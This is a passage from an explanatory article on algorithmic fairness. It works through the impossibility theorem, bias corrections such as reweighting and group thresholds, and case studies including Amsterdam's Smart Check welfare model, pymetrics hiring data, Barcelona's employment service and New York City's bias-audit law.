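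Long's second argument concerns a programme that gives money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants at the same risk were paid. This is a strong objection to demanding equal false positive rates everywhere. Long accepts that these rates can still matter indirectly, for example if detaining many harmless people from one neighbourhood does more damage than detaining the same number from several.

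Chouldechova is more concerned with how the scores affect people. Suppose a court sentenced everyone with a medium or high score to 12 months and everyone else to two. On the Broward County figures, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two months longer on average than white defendants who did not reoffend, even if the scores were calibrated. If the court instead used the same scores to offer help with housing, Black defendants would benefit from being flagged more often.

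The best criterion may therefore depend on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor interprets. Someone who accepts this can call a system fair for a particular use without claiming that it meets every definition, but they must still explain their choice of criterion to people who prefer one that the system fails.

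Some complaints do not compare groups, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A defendant might object that a court should never detain anyone because of a prediction. The theorem does not address that objection, and Long himself thinks the fairest course is probably to abolish most pre-trial detention.

### Where the base rates come from

The theorem takes the difference in base rates as given. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) argues that researchers reach an impossibility because they study a single decision in isolation. Drawing on theories of substantive equality, he wants them to also look at the social conditions around it. On this view, if poverty leads to more rearrests in one group, the injustice lies largely in the poverty, and adjusting a threshold will do little about it.

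That seems right about the long run, and a county that reduced the difference in rearrests would also weaken the conflict between the criteria. But a judge has to decide about today's defendants before any such reform could take effect. Green's argument is a reason for the judge to ask what a high score should lead to, but it is less useful for choosing between the criteria if a high score must lead to detention.

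People may also change their behaviour in response to a decision rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a rule can then equalise error rates and positive predictive value across groups at the same time, even when the groups face different costs. Chouldechova's formula implies that an imperfect system can do this only if the groups' base rates end up equal. The result therefore depends on people understanding the rule and being able to act on it, which is more plausible for a tax rule than for a secret risk score.

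### When the recorded base rates are wrong

The recorded difference between 51% and 39% may itself be partly an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports a data-processing mistake in the two-year reoffending figures that ProPublica compiled and many researchers have since reused.

A deeper problem is that the recorded rates are based on arrests rather than reoffending. In the court example, the recorded base rates of 50% and 30% could arise even if half of the defendants in both groups reoffended. This would happen if police arrested every reoffender in the first group but only 60% of those in the second, whether or not the court had flagged them.

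| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged and arrested again | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged and actually reoffended | 300 | 300 |
| Positive predictive value, from arrests | 60% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value, from actual crimes | 60% | 100% |
| False positive rate, from actual crimes | 40% | 0% |

In the second group, all 120 of the apparent false positives did reoffend, but the police did not catch them. The true base rates are equal and all the wrong flags are in the first group, so the theorem does not justify the disparity. In the records, however, the flags look equally reliable in both groups, and the difference in base rates appears to explain the gap in false positives.

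This is an extreme case, and arrest records for violent crime do not consistently exaggerate offending by Black people. Long agrees that biased policing would make COMPAS scores misleading to a judge who reads them as the risk of crime. He would correct the scores for that bias instead of equalising false positive rates, because the two changes could work in opposite directions. Anyone making that correction would need to know how arrests relate to crimes in each group, and so would a vendor who uses the theorem to defend unequal error rates.

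## Correcting a model's bias before it goes live

A developer who has chosen a fairness criterion can try to bring a model closer to meeting it by changing the training data, the training process or the decision thresholds.

Before training, the developer can change the data by giving some past cases more weight than others, or by rewriting the inputs so that they carry less information about a person's group. During training, the developer can add a constraint to the optimisation, such as a limit on how strongly scores may vary with sex. After training, the office that uses the model can set a different threshold for each group without changing the scores.

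An office that buys a finished model usually cannot retrain it, so it may have to rely on setting different score thresholds for different groups. But it must then know each applicant's group when it makes a decision, and it will openly treat people with the same score differently.

### How reweighting works

Reweighting adjusts the training data so that the outcome appears equally common in every group. Each past case gets the weight

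weight = expected number of such cases / actual number of such cases

The expected number is how many there would be if group and outcome were unrelated.

Suppose the welfare office has 1,000 past applications, of which 480 contained an overpayment. People born abroad sent in 400 of the 1,000 applications, and 240 of those 400 contained an overpayment. If place of birth made no difference, the expected number would be 48% of 400, or 192. Each of the 240 cases therefore gets a weight of 192/240, or 0.8.

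| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| With an overpayment | 240 × 1.20 = 288 | 240 × 0.80 = 192 |
| No overpayment | 360 × 0.87 = 312 | 160 × 1.30 = 208 |
| Overpayment rate before weighting | 40% | 60% |
| Overpayment rate after weighting | 48% | 48% |

A model trained only on place of birth would now score everyone 0.48. A model with other inputs will rely less on those that predicted overpayments mainly because they indicated who was born abroad, though its scores may still differ between the groups.

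The weights are the same whatever caused the original difference. If investigators had wrongly recorded overpayments by people born abroad, reweighting would correct some of the error. If the difference was real, the reweighted model would underestimate the risk for people born abroad and overestimate it for everyone else.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators there can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

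Independent evaluations of working public systems are rare, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes. Amsterdam was unusually open, giving its code and several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the reporters' tests themselves and sent back the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes.

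Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxy inputs such as postcodes. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of those cases worth investigating, whereas in ordinary work caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

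In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates told the city to stop, arguing that the system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other inputs in response, but continued.

For its main test of fairness, the city chose the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm, and that this burden should fall equally on all groups. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first model:

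| | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

The base rate, meaning the share of applicants worth investigating, can be calculated for each group from these figures. The model wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants, and these people were 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate. Applicants with nothing to investigate were therefore 17.68/43.88, or about 40%, of the group, which puts the base rate at about 60%. The same calculation gives about 47% for Dutch applicants. Rates this high suggest that the figures describe past investigations rather than everyday applications.

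The measures point in opposite directions, as they did for COMPAS. With unequal base rates, no imperfect model could have made them all equal.

The city's criterion also depends on the base rates. Suppose the city had cut the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.70%, the same as for Dutch applicants. Their false positive rate would have been 13.70/40.3, or 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. The model would have passed the city's test, but non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have faced a higher risk of being flagged.

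### The correction and the pilot

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

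The data scientists then reweighted the training data by nationality. They gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality whose cases were worth investigating, and more to those whose cases were not. For people with a Western nationality they did the reverse. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

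Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting had the side effect of widening that gap. The city did not notice because it had not compared applicants with and without children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of a similar problem, that a model corrected for migration background could still treat migrant women unfairly.

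In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. Both original biases reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

Accounts of the model's overall performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigating. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the final evaluation found better performance and fewer false positives but was inconclusive on bias. The dispute is hard to settle because, according to the reporters, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving nothing to compare it with.

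Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

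### Why the bias reversed

The threshold probably explains much of the extra flagging. About half of the cases the model had learned from were worth investigating. Caseworkers flagged 7% of new applications, though the true share worth investigating may have been different. If it was 7%, and the new applications otherwise looked like the old ones, the odds behind each score should have been about 13 times lower. A score of 0.56 would then have meant a risk of only about 9%. To investigate only people whose risk was above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low, but does not think this explains why the bias changed direction.

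The lower base rate does not explain it either. If the corrected model wrongly flagged equal shares of both groups when their base rates were 60% and 47%, its false positive rate must have been 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones. Had those rates carried over to a population where both base rates were 7%, the model would have wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged more Dutch ones. So the false positive rates had probably changed. One possible reason is that ordinary applicants had different finances and histories from the people caseworkers had chosen to investigate.

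Chance could also account for part of the result. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or 22% more women than men. A gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, a gap at least that large would occur between 3% and 4% of the time. The city was therefore reasonable to call the bias analysis inconclusive, unless the model made a great many errors.

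The label was another weakness because, as the city admitted, staff could interpret "worth investigating" in different ways. If the staff who checked the pilot's flags were stricter or more lenient than those who labelled the training data, the measured bias could have changed even if the model had not.

Reweighting may also have overcorrected. If part of the recorded difference between nationalities was real, the new weights would have made the model overestimate the risk for Dutch applicants. This fits the reversal by nationality, but it does not obviously explain the reversal by sex, since the city had not tried to correct bias by sex. A mixture of overcorrection and chance seems most likely, but group totals are not enough to confirm this.

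### Whether improving one measure must worsen another

In Amsterdam, reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates but widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports says such a result is mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ, and that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

This claim is stronger than the theorem, which shows only that the gaps cannot all be zero. They can still all shrink together. The table compares the first model's results, for 1,000 applicants in each group, with those of two invented models at the same base rates.

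| | First model | More accurate for both groups | Less accurate for non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch: rightly and wrongly flagged | 354 and 177 | 400 and 100 | 288 and 162 |
| Dutch: rightly and wrongly flagged | 209 and 137 | 330 and 100 | 209 and 137 |
| Gap in share flagged | 18.5 points | 7.0 points | 10.4 points |
| Gap in false positive rate | 18.0 points | 5.9 points | 14.3 points |
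| Gap in share of flags that are wrong | 6.3 points | 3.3 points | 3.6 points |

Both invented models reduce all three gaps, one of them by making better predictions. The other is no better for Dutch applicants and makes more mistakes about non-Dutch ones, so smaller gaps do not necessarily mean that anyone is better off.

The reporters' claim is closer to the truth if a city can change only the thresholds. Raising the threshold for non-Dutch applicants would have lowered their false positive rate. But it would normally also have made flags for non-Dutch applicants more reliable, and these were already more reliable than flags for Dutch applicants.

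### What corrections cost in accuracy

Austria's public employment service began piloting a model called AMAS in 2018 to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. The service planned to concentrate its support on people with middling prospects and offer less to those with very good or very poor ones. The data protection authority banned the system in 2020, and the case was still before the courts in early 2025.

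Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, rebuilt the version for young adults from its published formula and tested it with data on 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna. They also trained a similar model of their own and corrected it in four ways. In this study a false positive is someone wrongly predicted to find work, who would therefore miss out on support. Both original models made this mistake more often with women. These are the results for the researchers' own model:

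| Correction | Accuracy | Gap between women and men in share predicted to find work | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 30 points | 23 points |
| Reweighting | 66% | 10 points | 9 points |
| Rewritten inputs | 64% | 9 points | 6 points |
| Constraint during training | 66% | 12 points | 0 points |
| Separate thresholds | 65% | 3 points | 3 points |

The paper's summary states that most corrections improved fairness "without compromising performance", but accuracy fell by three to five points. The loss is modest, but the model had little accuracy to lose. Only about a third of the job seekers found work, so a prediction that nobody would find work would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The researchers also tested the models on only about 200 people, so a three-point difference is about six people.

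Both gaps shrank under every correction, which is further evidence that "always" is too strong. But Achterhold and colleagues did not compare how reliable the predictions were for women and for men, the kind of measure that got worse in Amsterdam.

Stronger evidence that corrections can be cheap comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programmes with limited places:

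- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador
- help for 1,000 school fundraising projects on an American website (a hypothetical programme, using real data)

In each case the researchers wanted the programme to reach the same share of people in need in every group. Without a correction, the share of at-risk people the Kansas model found was at least 40% higher among white people than among Black people. The researchers used earlier data to set a separate threshold for each group, then tested the thresholds on later cases. The thresholds greatly reduced the gaps, and the share of places that went to people in need changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

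Correcting the bias probably meant reaching only slightly fewer people in need, because the people on either side of the cut-off had similar risks. If a programme gave 50 of its 500 places to people with a 50% risk instead of people with a 54% risk, it would reach two fewer people in need on average, equivalent to 0.4% of its places.

Rodolfa and colleagues warn that correcting bias could reduce accuracy more in programmes with more places, or where a model predicts much less well for one group. They also studied only programmes that offer help, and equalised only one error rate. Amsterdam was trying to control a different error, false accusations, so their result does not show that the city could have corrected Smart Check with little loss of accuracy.

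Equalising two error rates can substantially reduce a model's accuracy. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) used American census survey data to predict outcomes such as income and employment. Setting separate thresholds to equalise false positive and false negative rates across groups reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. On a measure that gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome, the losses were smaller, at 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-off combination. Tomar explains that thresholds cannot improve predictions for the hardest-to-predict group, so the method equalises the rates by making predictions worse for the others.

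### Levelling down

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that standard corrections for bias often do this, and they use lung cancer screening as an example.

Suppose 100 Black patients and 100 white patients will develop cancer, and a model identifies 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white ones. The hospital lowers the threshold for Black patients until the model finds 70 of them, and decides that lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. It could then close the remaining gap by raising the threshold for white patients until the model finds only 70 of them. The model would then miss cancer in ten more white patients without helping any Black patients.

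Developers usually set software to equalise a rate between two groups while losing as little accuracy as possible. The software can therefore lower the higher rate as well as raise the lower one, because changing the least certain decisions in both groups loses the least accuracy. Raising the lower rate all the way to the higher one would mean changing more certain decisions, which would reduce accuracy further.

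Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The corrections, which included reweighting, raised the chosen rate for one sex and lowered it for the other. Fairness reports often give only the gap between groups, which hides that one group is worse off.

*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates avoidable levelling down from losses to one group that a shortage makes necessary. If the hospital can scan only a fixed number of people, scanning fewer white patients may allow it to scan more Black patients. The same was true of the 500 outreach places in Kansas. But Meta's correction for housing adverts often meant that both groups saw an advert less. Imana and colleagues point out that the legal settlement set targets for balance without requiring Meta to maintain the total number of showings.

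Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. A hospital might insist, for example, that its model find at least 70% of cancers in each group. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, can impose such a minimum. A minimum alone still allows the software to lower the rate for a group that is above it, so the toolkit has a separate setting to prevent this.

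Amsterdam's criterion had no such safeguard. The city could have satisfied it with the first model by wrongly flagging 17.68% of Dutch applicants instead of 13.70%. That would have meant 40 more needless investigations per 1,000 Dutch applicants, and no fewer for anyone else. A limit on the share of any group that the model could wrongly flag would have ruled this out. But to stay within a strict limit, the city would have had to build a more accurate model or flag fewer people and miss more mistakes in applications.

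## What a bias audit can establish

Amsterdam measured how its model treated live applicants and discovered that its correction had gone wrong. A bias audit is this kind of measurement, and employers and software companies often publish one as evidence that a hiring system is fair. The figures can be correct and still support much less than the company claims, because they depend on which groups, jobs and dates somebody chose to compare.

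### The four-fifths rule

Hiring audits in the United States usually rely on a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who get through, and divides it by the highest rate of any group to get the group's impact ratio. A ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure substantially disadvantages the group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which just passes.

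A small employer could easily fall below 0.8 by chance, so auditors also test whether the gap is statistically significant. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use the formula

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If both groups really had the same chance of selection, a gap that gave a z of 1.96 or more in either direction would occur about 5% of the time. For the 100 men and 100 women, z is only 1.4.

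Adverse impact requires both an impact ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96, so the size of the employer matters. An employer that selects nine of 15 men and six of 15 women has a ratio of 0.67, but z is only 1.1, so the gap doesn't count as adverse impact. An employer that selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women has a z of 7.1, but its ratio is 0.9, so that gap isn't adverse impact either.

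The rule also compares selection rates and ignores rejection rates. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a test, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above the rule's threshold, yet women fail it five times as often as men.

Failing the rule does not prove that an employer broke the law. It can prompt an investigation, in which the employer may show that the procedure serves a real business need and that no alternative with a less discriminatory effect would meet that need.

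### Two jobs that fail and a total that passes

Suppose a company uses the same software to screen applicants for two jobs.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 420 of 700 (60%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 0.75 | 6.1 |
| Office job | 90 of 300 (30%) | 280 of 700 (40%) | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| Both jobs | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 0.98 | 0.4 |

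Black applicants are selected at a significantly lower rate for both jobs, but the combined rates are almost equal. Most Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, which accepts most people, and this raises their overall rate.

A total can also fail when neither job does. If the software selected 80% of both groups for the warehouse and 40% of both for the office, but most Black applicants applied for the office job, the overall ratio could be 0.76. An auditor checking many small jobs can avoid both mistakes by averaging the gaps within each job instead of adding all the applicants together. That average would still hide gaps in opposite directions, as in Bommasani and colleagues' hypothetical example of software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, in equal numbers.

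### The pymetrics data

Bommasani and colleagues found this problem on a large scale in data from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommended applicants whose play resembled the employees'. The average position had 2,404 applications, so a hiring manager was unlikely to look at anyone the model had not recommended.

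The data covered 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published pooled results that gave no cause for concern. Bommasani and colleagues got similar pooled results, then tested each position separately, excluding positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
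|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions together | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions together | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants were a tenth of those tested but received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. If Black applicants for those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have been recommended.

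Few positions had adverse impact by sex alone, but analysing race and sex together showed a larger problem, as in the earlier discussion of subgroup fairness. Positions with adverse impact on Black women received 44% of Black women's applications.

These gaps appeared even though the games included no questions about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. In an earlier study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. It is unclear why the constraint did not hold, but the applicants may have differed from the people on whom pymetrics had tested the model.

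The results are limited because only about 40% of applicants stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they therefore undercounted the people and positions affected. That is plausible, but the ratios could be higher or lower if the applicants who didn't state their race had different results from those who did.

Testing hundreds of positions will also turn up some gaps by chance. Without correcting for this, 136 positions would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants. The figure of 82 comes after a standard correction that aims to keep false findings to about 5% of those reported, or roughly four positions. The number of false findings may be a little higher, because the test compares each group with whichever group did best, and that group's result may be partly due to chance.

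Finally, nobody measured whether the games predicted how well people would do the job. If they did, some of the gaps might be defensible, but if they didn't, employers turned away thousands of people for no good reason.

### Rejection by every employer

When many employers buy from the same vendor, the same applicants can be rejected by all of them, and no impact ratio would reveal this. Suppose two employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, a quarter of the people who apply to both will be rejected twice. If they use the same model, half of them will be. Each employer's selection rates are the same either way, so auditing either one alone would not show the difference.

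At pymetrics, 42 models served more than one company, though few people applied to two employers that shared a model. More often, different models assessed the same game results, because applicants could play the games only once every 330 days. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would have left about 3% without one (0.418⁴). Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4%, or roughly 20, got no recommendation.

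Because some positions are much harder to get than others, Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate. Total rejection was still more common than chance would explain, whatever the number of applications. They also reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. By contrast, the rate of total rejection in that experiment was close to what unrelated decisions would produce. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing a vendor.

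Sensible employers may all turn down the same unsuitable person, so being rejected everywhere does not prove that anyone made a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of the applicants' ability. But when pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant got at least 52 recommendations, so nobody in the sample was unsuitable for everything. In a simulation where people applied to a realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been unrelated.

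An applicant whom one employer misjudges can try another, but if both employers use the same vendor, the vendor can repeat the misjudgement. Discrimination law offers little help to the people affected unless they share a protected trait.

### Barcelona's employment service

Pooling can also mislead when people make most of the decisions. Barcelona Activa, a city agency, matches job seekers with employers. Its staff search for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue and send employers a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, Gemma Galdón-Clavell, who runs the auditing company Eticas, analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

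Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less even.

| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
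| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

Women did as well as men when competing for part-time and low-paid work, but worse for full-time and better-paid work. Staff also matched women with vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average than for men, and the average was still lower for women within 15 of 20 sectors.

Pooling only partly explains why the totals looked so equal. The totals compare registration with hiring, whereas the gaps in the table arose at shortlisting. The hiring figures are also less reliable than the shortlisting ones, because the agency does not systematically record what employers do with a shortlist.

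People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce, but the data contained none. They may not have registered, or someone may have removed their records. Either way, a comparison of selection rates cannot detect unfairness to people who are missing from the data.

The results also depended on the year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both rates would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points, so women's relative chances improved. Nobody knows why, or whether the improvement lasted.

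The audit could not establish who or what caused the gaps. The data did not include candidates' skills or experience, TalentClue did not disclose how it ranked people, and the agency kept no record of its staff's searches. The platform let staff filter candidates by age and sex, but no one can tell how often they did.

### How a true statement can mislead

An employer or vendor could accurately report any of the results in the middle column below and leave out the one on the right.

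| Choice | Reported result | Omitted result |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 98% of men and 90% of women pass a test, a ratio of 0.92 | The test rejects women five times as often |
| Groups | Fewer than 2% of pymetrics positions had adverse impact on women | Positions with adverse impact on Black women received 44% of their applications |
| Pooling | The overall impact ratio for Black applicants at pymetrics was 0.90 | 82 positions had adverse impact on them |
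| Stage | Women were about half of those registered in Barcelona and half of those hired | Staff shortlisted women 24% less often than men for full-time jobs |
| Date | Barcelona's shortlisting gap was 1.3 points in 2022 | It was 6.5 points in 2017 |

*Applied and Filtered* cites a 2019 account by Andrew Selbst and colleagues of five "abstraction traps", which people fall into when they treat fairness as a property of software in isolation from the people and institutions that use it. For example, some pymetrics clients saw a simple recommendation, while others saw applicants sorted into five bands. An audit of the model alone would give the same result for both, though the employers might interview different people.

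A rejected applicant also cannot learn from group figures whether the system wronged them in particular. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes rescoring each candidate as if they belonged to the advantaged group and flagging anyone whose result changes. This would show a human reviewer which decisions to examine first. But the method can detect only the effects of traits and proxies that someone has listed, and Barach tested it on census and court data rather than job applications.

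### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The audit must report impact ratios by sex and race, including combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

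The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than anything else or uses it to overrule other evidence, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition. *Applied and Filtered* reports that Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found published audits for only 5%. This does not show how many of the others broke the law and how many had concluded that it did not apply to them.

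*Applied and Filtered* adds that 96% of the published audits reported passing ratios. In Gerchick and colleagues' account of the same finding, 96% of the impact ratios passed, which is a much weaker result because one audit contains many ratios. Of the 116 audits they found up to November 2024, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

An audit that follows the rules can still reveal little about the employer that publishes it. The city lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue with some identical results. An auditor may also leave out data from certain periods if the audit discloses this, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

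If there are too few real applicants, an auditor may use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used a random number generator to make up applicants' scores, so its results reflected the generator rather than the system being audited.

For tools that score people, the audit must report how many in each group scored above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but 15 of the top 20 are men. The published impact ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, the impact ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33.

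Missing data is the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 55% of white applicants and 50 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, for an impact ratio of 0.91. Another 25 applicants did not state their race. If all 25 were Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 50/125, or 40%, and the ratio would be 0.73. If the tool selected all 25 instead, the rate would be 75/125, or 60%, and the ratio would be 1.09.

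Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many people were missing. In the unlikely worst case, where everyone missing belonged to a single group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its "candidate screening features are not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

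In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department responsible. That department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

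The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from a company that carries out bias audits. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a way of finding violations that nobody had complained about. In 2026 the New York City Council passed *Local Law No. 25*, which requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

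### The law in the United States and Europe

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against job discrimination in the United States. Under it, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a group without a good business reason, even if nobody intended the exclusion. This is disparate-impact liability, and the four-fifths rule grew out of it.

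In 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact liability a low priority. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the effect on employment policy remained unclear. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. States also have their own laws. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to tell people when they use AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

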